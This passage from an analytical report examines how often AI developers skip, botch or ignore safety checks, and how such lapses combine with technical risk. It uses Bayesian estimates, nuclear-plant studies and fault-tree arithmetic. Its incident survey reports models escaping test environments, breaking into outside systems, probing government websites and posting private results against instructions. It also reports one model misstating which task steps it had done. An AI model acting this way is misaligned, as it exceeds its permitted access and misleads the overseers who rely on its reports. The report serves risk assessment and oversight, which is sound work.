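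The terms are still fairly generous. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but can't demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents it as meeting a different commitment, made under a voluntary accord with the White House. The programme is a pilot and could expand, so OpenAI may be delaying Altman's pledge rather than abandoning it.

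### Pressure, dismissals and culture

Other complaints concern organisational factors rather than a particular failed step. David Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He objects to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and wants precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

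Robinson was in a good position to judge, and his complaint is consistent with the executives' reported reply about release dates. But an analyst can't do much with "not enough care" without knowing which tests were affected and in which launches.

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and that former colleagues are now more afraid to talk. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies abandoning its safety commitments. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If former colleagues are more afraid to talk, future warnings will be less likely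 to reach anyone, and the company will seem to have fewer problems.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists. Reorganising a team is not a process failure, but it becomes relevant if it leaves no one to carry out some check, which nobody has established here.

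The table sorts the more specific cases by kind. All dates are in 2026.

| Kind | When | Step that failed or changed | Developer's response | Status and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check skipped, or release standard broken | June to September | OpenAI released three models without the risk ratings in its framework | "Confident" that it complied with the law | Omission documented, breach alleged (Forlini) |
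| Check carried out wrongly | Disclosed July | Anthropic's test environment stayed online by mistake | Notified those affected; suspended some tests and training | Admitted (NDTV) |
| Check carried out wrongly | Disclosed August | A misconfigured test let Meta's model onto the internet | Blamed the set-up of an outside firm's test | Admitted (KTVU) |
| Unclear, possibly a check carried out wrongly | May, disclosed September | Google's model broke into three companies during a test | Disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry | Incident admitted (KTVU) |
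| Warning ignored | Months before July | OpenAI staff warned of poor monitoring during tests | Executives said the tests had to move fast | Warning documented, inaction alleged (The New York Times) |
| Warning ignored or misjudged | May and June | OpenAI let evaluations continue after signs of escape | Says it could have responded earlier | Admitted (OpenAI) |
| Standard openly lowered | February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Published the new framework | Documented (Semafor) |
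| Promise apparently narrowed | November | OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised | Says the programme meets its White House commitments | Documented, significance disputed (NPR) |

### Pauses and a cancelled launch

Developers have also stopped using a model when they didn't have to. In the spring of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model posted its test results on a public website despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI logged this and other misbehaviour, withdrew the model from internal use, and brought it back only after improving the safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that no law required this. OpenAI withdrew the model even though employees liked it and it was speeding up their work. But the company seems to have waited at least ten weeks after the incident to tell the public.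 In the meantime, it publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

OpenAI then paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, ABC News reported in August (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to Mother Jones, these had to include test environments strong enough to contain the models and live monitoring of their activity.

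Days later OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out.

The cancelled launch is better evidence of a working process than either training pause. OpenAI paused training after its agents had misbehaved outside the company, so those decisions show that it can react to trouble. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testing revealed a defect before release, someone compared the result with a standard, and the company held the model back at its own expense. An analyst would want to know how often that happens. The defect was dishonesty about finished work, not something like skill at making weapons, but a more dangerous finding would have to go through the same steps.

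Anthropic has also slowed down. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) covered its first pause alongside OpenAI's. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. He said no incident had prompted the decision. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff onto safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

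Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, he had recommended 60 to 90 days. No earlier rule required any wait, so this is a new check and not a lowered standard, though it is much weaker than what he recommended. Anthropic's share filing warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, and the same pressure affects the length of every future delay.

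### Failures without a denominator

Within about two months, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and at least three of them admitted a mistaken set-up or a missed warning. Analysts can no longer defend giving such failures a probability of zero, but deciding what the probability should be is much harder.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. California's complaint against OpenAI contains something close to a count of failures. The company, according to the complaint, has reported to the state more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 10% in 800 tests, but 1 in 10,000 in 800,000 tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests there were, and the attorney general's office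 told the Los Angeles Times that the company hadn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The 80 cases aren't a count of process failures, because they can include escapes from properly run tests and leave out careless tests that ended without an escape. Other figures are much higher. *Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI was investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed against five developers in November, refers to reports of thousands of cyberattacks and similar events across the industry. Much of the gap between 80 and tens of thousands probably comes from differences in what people count as an incident.

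Anthropic reported that its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. With three organisations hacked, that is about one for every 47,000 runs. This differs from the rate at which Anthropic set up its tests wrongly, because one configuration mistake could have affected a thousand runs, and in most of them the model may never have tried the open connection. An analyst would need to know how many separate set-ups the runs used, and how many were wrong, to calculate the rate of mistakes.

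Counting only within a known accident makes matters worse. OpenAI's timeline contains four warnings before it contained the agents: the observation in May and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff let the activity go on after the first two. Suppose an analyst concluded that OpenAI fails to act on half its warnings, and put that into the earlier chain in place of the invented one in ten. The path through ignored warnings would rise from 0.0004 to

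$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.002,$$

and the total from 0.0014 to 0.003, more than double.

That shows how much the number could matter, but a half is almost certainly wrong. The four warnings are on record because an attack followed. If staff had stopped the tests in May, there would have been no attack and no technical report, so a warning that was handled well would not have been recorded. OpenAI may handle hundreds of alerts a month correctly, and it may also miss many that lead to nothing.

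Differences in disclosure also distort comparisons between companies. A developer that reviews 141,000 runs will find more failures than one that reviews none, and Google's case came out after a newspaper asked about it. Statisticians can correct for unreported cases, but they need some information about how the reporting works. Until that information is available, a long list of admitted failures may mean that a developer is careless or that it looks harder for failures.

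Most of the known incidents come from cybersecurity tests, where a mistake can harm someone who notices. When testers rush a biological evaluation and miss a dangerous ability, there is no immediate victim, and the error may stay hidden until someone misuses the model. Skipped or shortened checks, the failure at the centre of the invented chain, are therefore the least likely to appear in public reports, so their scarcity in the table is weak evidence that they are rare.

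At least some of the missing numbers probably exist. Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, and somebody with his access could say in how many of them staff shortened or dropped a planned test. A count of two in 12, for example, would give a rate, though from a small sample at one company.

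## Whether the rate of process failure can be estimated

An analyst without a count of failures from inside a developer would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as staff surveys, written incident reports or expert opinion. Even with a count, the analyst would have to allow for the small number of failures in it and for failures that nobody recorded.

### Counting failures in a developer's records

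Suppose an auditor reviews a developer's last 40 releases and finds that staff skipped or shortened a planned evaluation in two of them. The raw rate is 5%. But with only 40 releases, a developer with a true rate of 3% or 10% could easily have produced the same count.

Bayesian statistics can express this uncertainty. The analyst begins with a probability distribution for the unknown rate, called the prior, and updates it with the record. A convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), which has a mean of $a/(a+b)$. To update it, the analyst adds the number of failures to $a$ and the number of successes to $b$. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is a common choice for someone who knows very little, because it has only as much weight as one observation. Two failures and 38 successes turn it into Beta(2.5, 38.5), with a mean of

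$$\frac{0.5 + 2}{0.5 + 0.5 + 40} = \frac{2.5}{41} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6%. The range around the mean is wide, with a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 1% and 15%.

Estimating the failure rate at 5%, from two recorded failures in 40 releases, assumes that the records are complete. If staff recorded only half of their failures, there were about four, which implies a true rate of about 10%.

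The auditor can estimate the share of failures they missed by having someone else check the same releases independently. Suppose the first auditor finds ten failures and the second finds eight, four of which are on both lists. The second auditor caught 40% of the failures that the first one found. If the second auditor caught the same share of all failures, those eight are about 40% of the total, so the total is about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method underestimates the total if some failures left no trace, since both auditors would miss them.

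A short record without failures puts only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. If each release has a probability $p$ of a process failure, the chance of 12 releases in a row without one is $(1-p)^{12}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 22%. A developer with 12 clean releases could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean releases, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. By then the developer's staff, deadlines and models would have changed so much that the early releases would be a poor guide to the next one.

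The analyst can get more data by counting planned tests instead of releases. But staff who drop one test to meet a deadline may drop several, so 12 releases with 30 tests each are less informative than 360 independent tests would be.

Outsiders can already audit the text of the safety frameworks that developers publish. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Readers could not have learned of 64% of the important changes from the developer's own account of the revision on a strict test, or of 30% on a looser test that accepts a mention of the general subject. On the strict test, developers left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings out of their accounts.

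These percentages are shares of changes, not of commitments, so they don't mean that developers drop three quarters of their promises. In one revision of Anthropic's framework, for instance, Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five important changes. The method also counts any change that both tightened and loosened a commitment as a weakening. A language model first sorted the changes, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, reviewed about a third of the results. Three further runs with the same model mostly agreed with one another, but no other person sorted the changes independently, so a consistent misreading by the model could remain in the results.

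Even a perfect count of weakened commitments would measure only changes in the written rules. A developer can keep running a test after deleting the promise to run it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the test is still run without the internal records.

### What nuclear plants' surveys and equipment data predict

Surveying employees is much easier than auditing 40 releases. If employees' opinions of their company's attitude to safety predicted how often things went wrong, an analyst could survey them instead of counting failures. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested this at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those then operating. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to complete a survey. Nearly half replied, giving 2,876 usable responses. Employees rated their agreement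 with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. They averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010 and in 2011.

The survey score had a correlation of −0.27 with unplanned reactor shutdowns in 2011, and −0.30 with elevated oversight, the closer supervision the NRC imposes on plants whose performance has slipped. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship, so sites with better scores tended to have slightly fewer shutdowns and slightly less oversight. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 7% for shutdowns and 9% for oversight. With only 63 sites, the true correlation with shutdowns could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49.

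A correlation this size hardly helps to predict what will happen at a particular plant. The correlation for shutdowns in 2010 was somewhat stronger, at −0.37. Sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 1.27. Knowing a site's survey score would reduce the typical error in predicting its shutdowns only from 1.27 to about 1.18.

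Some of the correlations also weakened within a year. The correlation between employees' opinion of their training and unplanned shutdowns went from −0.46 in 2010 to −0.09 in 2011. The performance measure closest to a process failure is the rate of harmful events caused by human error. Its correlation with the survey score went from −0.36 to −0.22, and the second figure is not statistically significant. Morrow and colleagues calculated 220 correlations, so about 11 would have looked significant by chance even if the survey predicted nothing. Many more than 11 did, which suggests a real relationship, but the strongest individual correlations are probably partly due to chance.

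Morrow and colleagues found no significant link between the overall score and worker injuries in either year, but they found links with several measures of how well people ran the plant. Only the first result fits the 2014 finding Pence reported, that surveys had no significant link with accident or incident rates.

None of this shows that a better safety culture caused the better performance. Competent managers may both foster a good safety culture and keep the equipment in good order. Shutdowns may also have lowered employees' opinion of the plant, since the 2010 performance figures cover the whole year and include some shutdowns from before the summer survey. Peters and colleagues add that this is a single study and that corroboration would be useful.

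Equipment records are better suited to a risk model because they count both failures and opportunities for failure. Peters and colleagues give figures for motor-operated valves that failed to open or close when needed. One plant had 14 failures in 3,844 attempts (0.36%), almost five times the industry rate of 0.08% (554 in 725,900). Another plant had no failures in 7,044 attempts, although about five would be expected at the industry rate.

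Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not reflect real differences in performance. Peters and colleagues warn that reporting is voluntary and that plants' reporting practices may explain some of the variation. If the first plant reported every failure and the rest of the industry reported about one in five, that difference would account for the whole gap. Valves also fail for reasons unrelated to the organisation, such as poor design.

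The valve data is a reason not to apply one industry-wide rate to every AI developer. An industry average might still serve as a starting point for a developer with few records, if the analyst puts a wide range around it. The developer's own results should count for more as they accumulate.

### Searching written reports

AI developers' launch notes, incident tickets and staff messages probably already contain a lot of evidence about process failures. Nuclear researchers have tried to estimate failure rates from similar material. *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors* (Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked in the study of poor training mentioned earlier.

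American plants keep a log of problems and what staff did about them. The researchers took one year of a single plant's log, which had about 50,000 entries, and kept the roughly 15,000 that were first reports of a problem. They searched these reports for keywords linked to each factor in their Bayesian network, such as the instructors' performance, and counted a factor at most once per report. They divided each count by the total number of reports to get a probability, then used the network to calculate the probability of poor training.

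This search produced the plant figure of 0.00023 reported earlier, which the researchers combined with the much higher figure from the literature to get a median of 0.0039. They had assumed a lower bound of 0.005 and an upper bound of 0.1 to decide how much error to allow in each figure. The plant figure and the combined median both fall below that range, so the two figures differ by more than the assumed errors can easily explain, and the median is more of a compromise between them than a measurement. Pence and colleagues say that the numbers are only for demonstration.

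They also explain why a share of reports isn't a failure rate. The number of reports depends on how readily staff write them, whereas a risk model needs the number of failures per opportunity to fail. Let $A$ be the number of reports that mention a certain failure, $A'$ the real number of such failures, $N_R$ the total number of reports and $N_D$ the number of opportunities. Then the true rate is

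$$\frac{A'}{N_D} = \frac{A}{N_R} \times \frac{N_R}{N_D} \times \frac{A'}{A}.$$

Searching a developer's records is not enough to estimate the rate of process failure, because the estimate also requires the number of evaluations planned and the share of failures that staff recorded. Suppose a search of an AI developer's 10,000 tickets finds 20 that each mention a different shortened evaluation, which is 0.2% of tickets. If staff mentioned only half of the shortened evaluations, there were 40 in total. If the developer planned 500 evaluations in that period, the true rate is 8%, which is 40 times the search result.

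The search can also misclassify text. A keyword search can't distinguish "we shortened the evaluation" from "we refused to shorten the evaluation", and at an AI developer the word "training" usually refers to training models, not staff. A language model would make fewer of these errors, but someone would still need to check a sample by hand to estimate its error rate.

### Asking experts, forecasters and language models

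Where records are missing, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. The people who know most about process failures usually work for the developer, which may bias their estimates. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, note that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to call a risk manageable, because a high rating may delay the launch or require money for extra controls.

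Honest experts make predictable mistakes too. Murphy and Matthews list four:

- Optimism leads people to underestimate how often things go wrong.
- Anchoring keeps later estimates close to the first number that someone mentions.
- Availability gives recent or memorable incidents too much weight.
- Confirmation bias leads assessors to look for evidence that the system is as safe as they already believe.

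These biases differ in direction. An employee's optimism may lower an estimate, while an outsider who has just read about the Hugging Face attack may guess too high.

Jackson and colleagues also mention that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the events they rate at 20% happen. Analysts can test this with questions whose answers they already know, such as how many of a developer's last ten releases had complete test results. But analysts turn to experts because they lack the records that would contain those answers.

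When experts disagree widely, the estimate depends heavily on how their answers are averaged. Suppose three experts put the chance of a skipped evaluation at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) is about 1.4%. Pence and colleagues caution that extreme answers can dominate the ordinary average and regard the geometric mean as more stable in such cases. Here, though, it is more stable because it largely discounts the one expert who is worried. That expert may be the only one who has worked at the company, so it would be better to ask the experts for their reasons before averaging their answers.

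Professional forecasters have less at stake than employees, and they can improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. But if a developer skips a test in secret, forecasters can't check their predictions against a public answer. Organisers of forecasting exercises can instead ask whether the developer will admit by a certain date that it skipped a test, but a forecaster could sensibly put the chance of an admission at 5% and the chance of a skipped test at 50%.

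Murray and colleagues showed that language models can stand in for experts cheaply by using simulated experts to extend their cyber estimates. This seems much less promising for process failures. The models' information is mostly public, so their answers are likely to reproduce the bias towards incidents that came to light. Ten simulated experts based on one model also share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between ten people with different experience. If the model comes from the developer under assessment, its answers may also be biased in that developer's favour. Analysts could check for these problems by comparing the models' answers with an audited record, once one exists.

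Expert opinion changes the estimate most when few releases are on record. Suppose an expert expects a failure rate of 20%, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten observations, which makes the prior Beta(2, 8). With 12 releases and no failures, the estimate is 2/22, or about 9%, compared with 4% under the nearly neutral prior used earlier. With two failures in 40 releases, the same opinion raises the estimate only from 6% to 8%.

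### Indicators and scores for written policies

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the usual subjective scores for likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. To judge how likely a system is to treat people unfairly, for example, an assessor would ask whether anyone had tested for unfair treatment, whether the use was new, and how often similar incidents had happened. They wrote their example list of risks for organisations outside the AI industry, but a similar list would suit an AI developer. It could include the number of weeks between the end of training and the launch, the share of planned tests that staff completed last time, and the average wait for a reply to a warning.

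Two assessors are more likely to agree on the answers to factual questions about a developer's processes than on a probability of failure, and an auditor can check those answers. Adding up the answers gives a score, but without records of how often organisations with similar scores failed, an analyst can't tell whether a score of 40 corresponds to a failure rate of 2% or 20%.

Some indicators are also hard to interpret. In 2010, one site in the nuclear study had 66 safety complaints to the NRC, while the average site had six. The site may have been badly run, or its employees may have been unusually willing to contact the regulator.

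One advantage of using safety framework scores is that they are already available. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be the obvious people to keep records of process failures.

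Nobody has shown that a good written policy predicts good conduct. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits.

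The known incidents can't settle the question. Anthropic had the highest score, and within eight months it had weakened its framework and disclosed that it had left a test environment open to the internet. But it found that error by searching its own records, which a developer with a worse framework might never have done.

Counting breaches of a company's own framework would favour companies with vague policies. A developer can break a promise of a three-week evaluation by an outside team in several ways, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate testing". Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment. A fair comparison would therefore need one list of steps for all developers, whatever their own frameworks require.

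Even with ideal data, 12 developers are too few for a good test. The correlation between framework scores and failure rates would have to be stronger than about −0.58 to be statistically significant. If it were only as strong as the −0.27 in the nuclear study, researchers would need about 100 developers to have a good chance of detecting it. Following the same 12 companies over many releases would help, because researchers could see whether a company's conduct changed after its policy did.

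### What analysts can bound now

The evidence supports rough figures for changes to published rules, but only loose limits for what happens inside a developer.

| Quantity | What analysts can say now | Record that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of framework changes that weaken or remove a commitment | About 75% in the 12 revisions that Zhu studied | A second sorting by independent people |
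| Share of important framework changes missing from the developer's account | 30% to 64%, depending on the test (Zhu) | A complete list of changes with every revision |
| Chance that staff skip or shorten a planned test | No measured rate; up to 22% even after 12 clean releases | Planned and actual length of every test |
| Chance that staff set up a test wrongly | Above zero, with no useful upper limit | Number of separate set-ups and how many were wrong |
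| Chance that staff fail to act on a warning | Above zero, with no useful upper limit | A log of all warnings, including those that led to nothing |
| Effect of schedule pressure on these rates | No figure | The same records, with the time left before launch |

A loose upper limit on the rate of process failure is sometimes enough to make a decision. Twelve clean releases are consistent with a chance of a skipped evaluation as high as 22%. In the invented chain from earlier, a 22% chance raises the total risk from 0.001 to 0.0019, and few decisions about catastrophic risk would change if the estimate doubled.

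The same limit is far too loose if a developer that skips the evaluation also omits its other safeguards. In the earlier example, that raised the total risk to 0.05. A 22% chance of such a lapse would make the overall risk 0.012, about 12 times the technical estimate. To be confident that these lapses raise the technical estimate by no more than half, the analyst would have to show that they happen in no more than about 1% of releases. If the only evidence is a record without lapses, that would take roughly 300 releases.

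## How process failures combine with technical risk

An analyst could know exactly how often a developer skips its tests and still not know how much risk this adds, because that depends on whether the skipped tests are spread across many releases or concentrated in a few. If the analyst reports the organisation as a separate input, the technical estimate and the skip rate may therefore both be correct and still not be enough to calculate the total risk.

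### Two checks under one deadline

Suppose a developer plans two checks for every new model, and a dangerous model passes only if both checks miss the danger. All the numbers in this example are invented. When staff do the checks properly, each one misses 5% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. This is the technical estimate.

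Now suppose that staff skip each check in 10% of releases, and that skipping one has no bearing on whether they skip the other. A skipped check always misses, so the chance that a given check misses is

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145,$$

and the chance that both miss is 0.145 × 0.145 = 0.021, or 2.1%. That is already about eight times the technical estimate.

The two checks are unlikely to be skipped independently, though, because both have the same launch deadline. Suppose schedule pressure affects 20% of releases, and staff skip each check 42% of the time under pressure and 2% of the time otherwise. Staff still skip each check 10% of the time on average (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10), so an auditor who looked at either check alone would see no difference from the previous case.

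The chance that a given check misses is now

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.05 = 0.449 \quad \text{under pressure, and}$$

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.069 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Squaring each figure gives the chance that both checks miss in that kind of release, about 20% under pressure and 0.5% otherwise. Weighting these by how common each kind of release is gives

$$0.2 \times 0.449^2 + 0.8 \times 0.069^2 = 0.0403 + 0.0038 = 0.044,$$

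or 4.4%. The risk has doubled although neither check's skip rate has changed, and the rushed fifth of releases accounts for about 91% of it.

Schedule pressure is a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several checks or safeguards fail together. As a result, a second check meant to catch what the first one missed is most likely to be absent when the first is also absent.

### What would reduce the risk most

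A developer with money for one improvement could buy better tests or make sure that staff run the ones it has. Better tests look very attractive under the technical estimate, because halving the miss rate of each check from 5% to 2.5% would cut that estimate by three quarters, from 0.25% to about 0.06%.

With schedule pressure in the calculation, the same improvement achieves little:

$$0.2 \times (0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.025)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.025)^2 = 0.039.$$

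The risk falls only from 4.4% to 3.9%, because a better test does nothing in a release where nobody runs it. Halving both skip rates, to 21% under pressure and 1% otherwise, works much better:

$$0.2 \times (0.21 + 0.79 \times 0.05)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.015.$$

That is 1.5%, about a third of the original risk. The table adds three other changes, each made on its own.

| Change | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
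|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Halve the technical miss rate | 3.9% |
| Halve the share of releases under pressure, to 10% | 2.4% |
| Add a third check like the other two, under the same deadline | 1.8% |
| Halve both skip rates | 1.5% |
| Add a third check that staff skip 10% of the time, with or without pressure | 0.6% |

The two versions of a third check have the same miss rate and average skip rate, but the one unaffected by the deadline leaves a third as much risk. An outside evaluator with a separate timetable might provide such a check, but one who gets access to the model a week before launch would not, because the deadline would affect that check too.

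Dependence can also lower the risk. Suppose instead that the model has two dangers, each check looks for a different one, and missing either is enough to cause harm. If staff skip the checks independently, the chance of at least one miss is 0.145 + 0.145 − 0.021 = 0.269. Under shared schedule pressure, it falls to 0.145 + 0.145 − 0.044 = 0.246 because the misses are concentrated in fewer releases. This reduction matters less if a model released with two undetected dangers is worse than a model with one.

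An analyst therefore has to know what the checks are for before deciding whether a shared cause of failure raises or lowers the total risk. Checks that back each other up are less useful when they fail together, and most of the protections developers rely on against catastrophe back each other up in this way.

### Competent checks can miss the same danger

The technical estimate of 0.25% also assumes that the tests miss dangers independently of each other. That assumption may be wrong even if staff never skip anything, because two good tests can both miss a danger that is hard to find.

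Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and concluded that any analysis of such systems has to include dependent errors. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

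That paper also reports a recent repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs came from 23 models and were in three languages, but still had substantial failures in common. An AI developer that uses one model to write its safeguards and a closely related model to test them should expect more shared failures than this.

In *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave the problem a mathematical form, built on a measure of how strongly errors tend to coincide. The two-check example shows why this matters. Suppose one danger in ten is subtle, and each check misses subtle dangers 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. The average miss rate is still 5%, but both checks now miss

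$$0.1 \times 0.41^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 = 0.017,$$

or 1.7%, nearly seven times the technical estimate. Adding the same schedule pressure as before brings the total to 5.6%.

The arithmetic is the same as for schedule pressure, but the remedy is different. Detecting a subtle danger requires a different kind of test, and paying staff to finish the existing tests on time won't reveal it. An analyst who sees two checks fail together needs to find out whether schedule pressure or a subtle danger is responsible.

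Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance of total failure can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and tentatively found that those with a low "safety tax" (the money or performance given up to make a system safe) share almost all their weaknesses. One of the seven general weaknesses they list is an unwillingness to accept this tax, which mainly threatens the techniques where it is high, because a developer might never adopt them. The comparison is a judgement based on the literature, not a measurement, but it suggests that a developer's incentives can also determine how independent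 its technical protections are.

### When a separate input loses nothing

An assessor might report a technical estimate of 0.25% and, in a second document, a 10% skip rate for each check. Even if both figures are right, a reader who wants the total risk has to work out what happens in each of four situations.

| What staff did | Chance that a dangerous model passes | How often, if skips are independent | How often, with schedule pressure |
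|---|---|---|---|
| Ran both checks | 0.25% | 81% | 83.56% |
| Skipped only the first | 5% | 9% | 6.44% |
| Skipped only the second | 5% | 9% | 6.44% |
| Skipped both | 100% | 1% | 3.56% |
| **Total** | | **2.1%** | **4.4%** |

The total in each case comes from multiplying the chance of passing in every situation by how often that situation occurs, then adding the results. If $s$ stands for a combination of process states, such as "first check run, second skipped", then

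$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{pass} \mid s) \times P(s).$$

For a separate input to be equivalent to a single model under this identity, the assessor must report both the risk for every combination of process states and the probability of each combination. The reader can then calculate the sum and get exactly the figure that an integrated model would have produced.

Without the joint probabilities, the reader can only find a range. Let $j$ be the chance that staff skip both checks. With a 10% skip rate for each, the sum in the formula simplifies to

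$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.012 + 0.9025\,j.$$

Given the two skip rates, $j$ could be anywhere from 0 (if staff never skip both checks in the same release) to 0.10 (if they always skip both or neither), so the total could be anywhere from 1.2% to 10.2%. The separate skip rates would be enough only if skipping one check added the same risk whether or not the other was skipped. But the checks back each other up, so skipping one adds more risk when the other is also skipped.

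The first half of the condition is also hard to meet. The risk model must cover the situations in which the process failed as well as the one in which everything went to plan, so a single technical estimate is never sufficient. A general report that the developer has a "weak safety culture" can't be combined with that estimate, although it may help someone decide what to inspect.

The list of states also has to include every feature of the process that changes the technical risk. If hurried testers who complete a check miss 15% of dangers instead of 5%, the total is 5.5%, but an assessor who recorded only "run" or "skipped" would still calculate 4.4%. The list needs a third state for hurried checks.

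Finally, the probabilities have to apply to dangerous models, which may differ from the average release. A company may be under the most pressure to launch its most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. If pressure affects 40% of releases of dangerous models, instead of the 20% that an audit of all releases would find, then 8.3% of dangerous models pass. Even a perfectly accurate audit would understate the risk by almost half because it averages over all releases.

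An assessor can separately estimate all four combinations of two checks, but ten steps that staff either carry out or skip have 1,024 combinations, and nobody will estimate all of those. An assessor who thinks that schedule pressure is the only link between the steps needs 21 numbers: the chance of pressure, and each step's skip rates with and without it. But using this shortcut means modelling the organisation. In practice, a separate input that meets the condition will usually be half of an integrated model, so whether the organisation is modelled separately matters less than whether anyone has estimated how its failures occur together.

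### Fault trees, networks and models that change over time

Nuclear analysts have had to represent shared causes since the 1970s, mostly by adding an event to the fault tree in which several backups fail at once. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* calls this the main way current risk assessments capture some of the effect of organisations, "however approximate the assessment may be". Such a failure needs a shared cause, such as poor maintenance, and a coupling factor, something that exposes several components to that cause. At an AI developer, the cause might be a fixed launch date, and the coupling factor might be a single manager who controls the time for both checks.

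To find the probability of the extra event, analysts often use a ratio called the alpha factor, which O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, describe as one of the most widely adopted approaches. For a pair of components, it is the share of failure events in which both failed:

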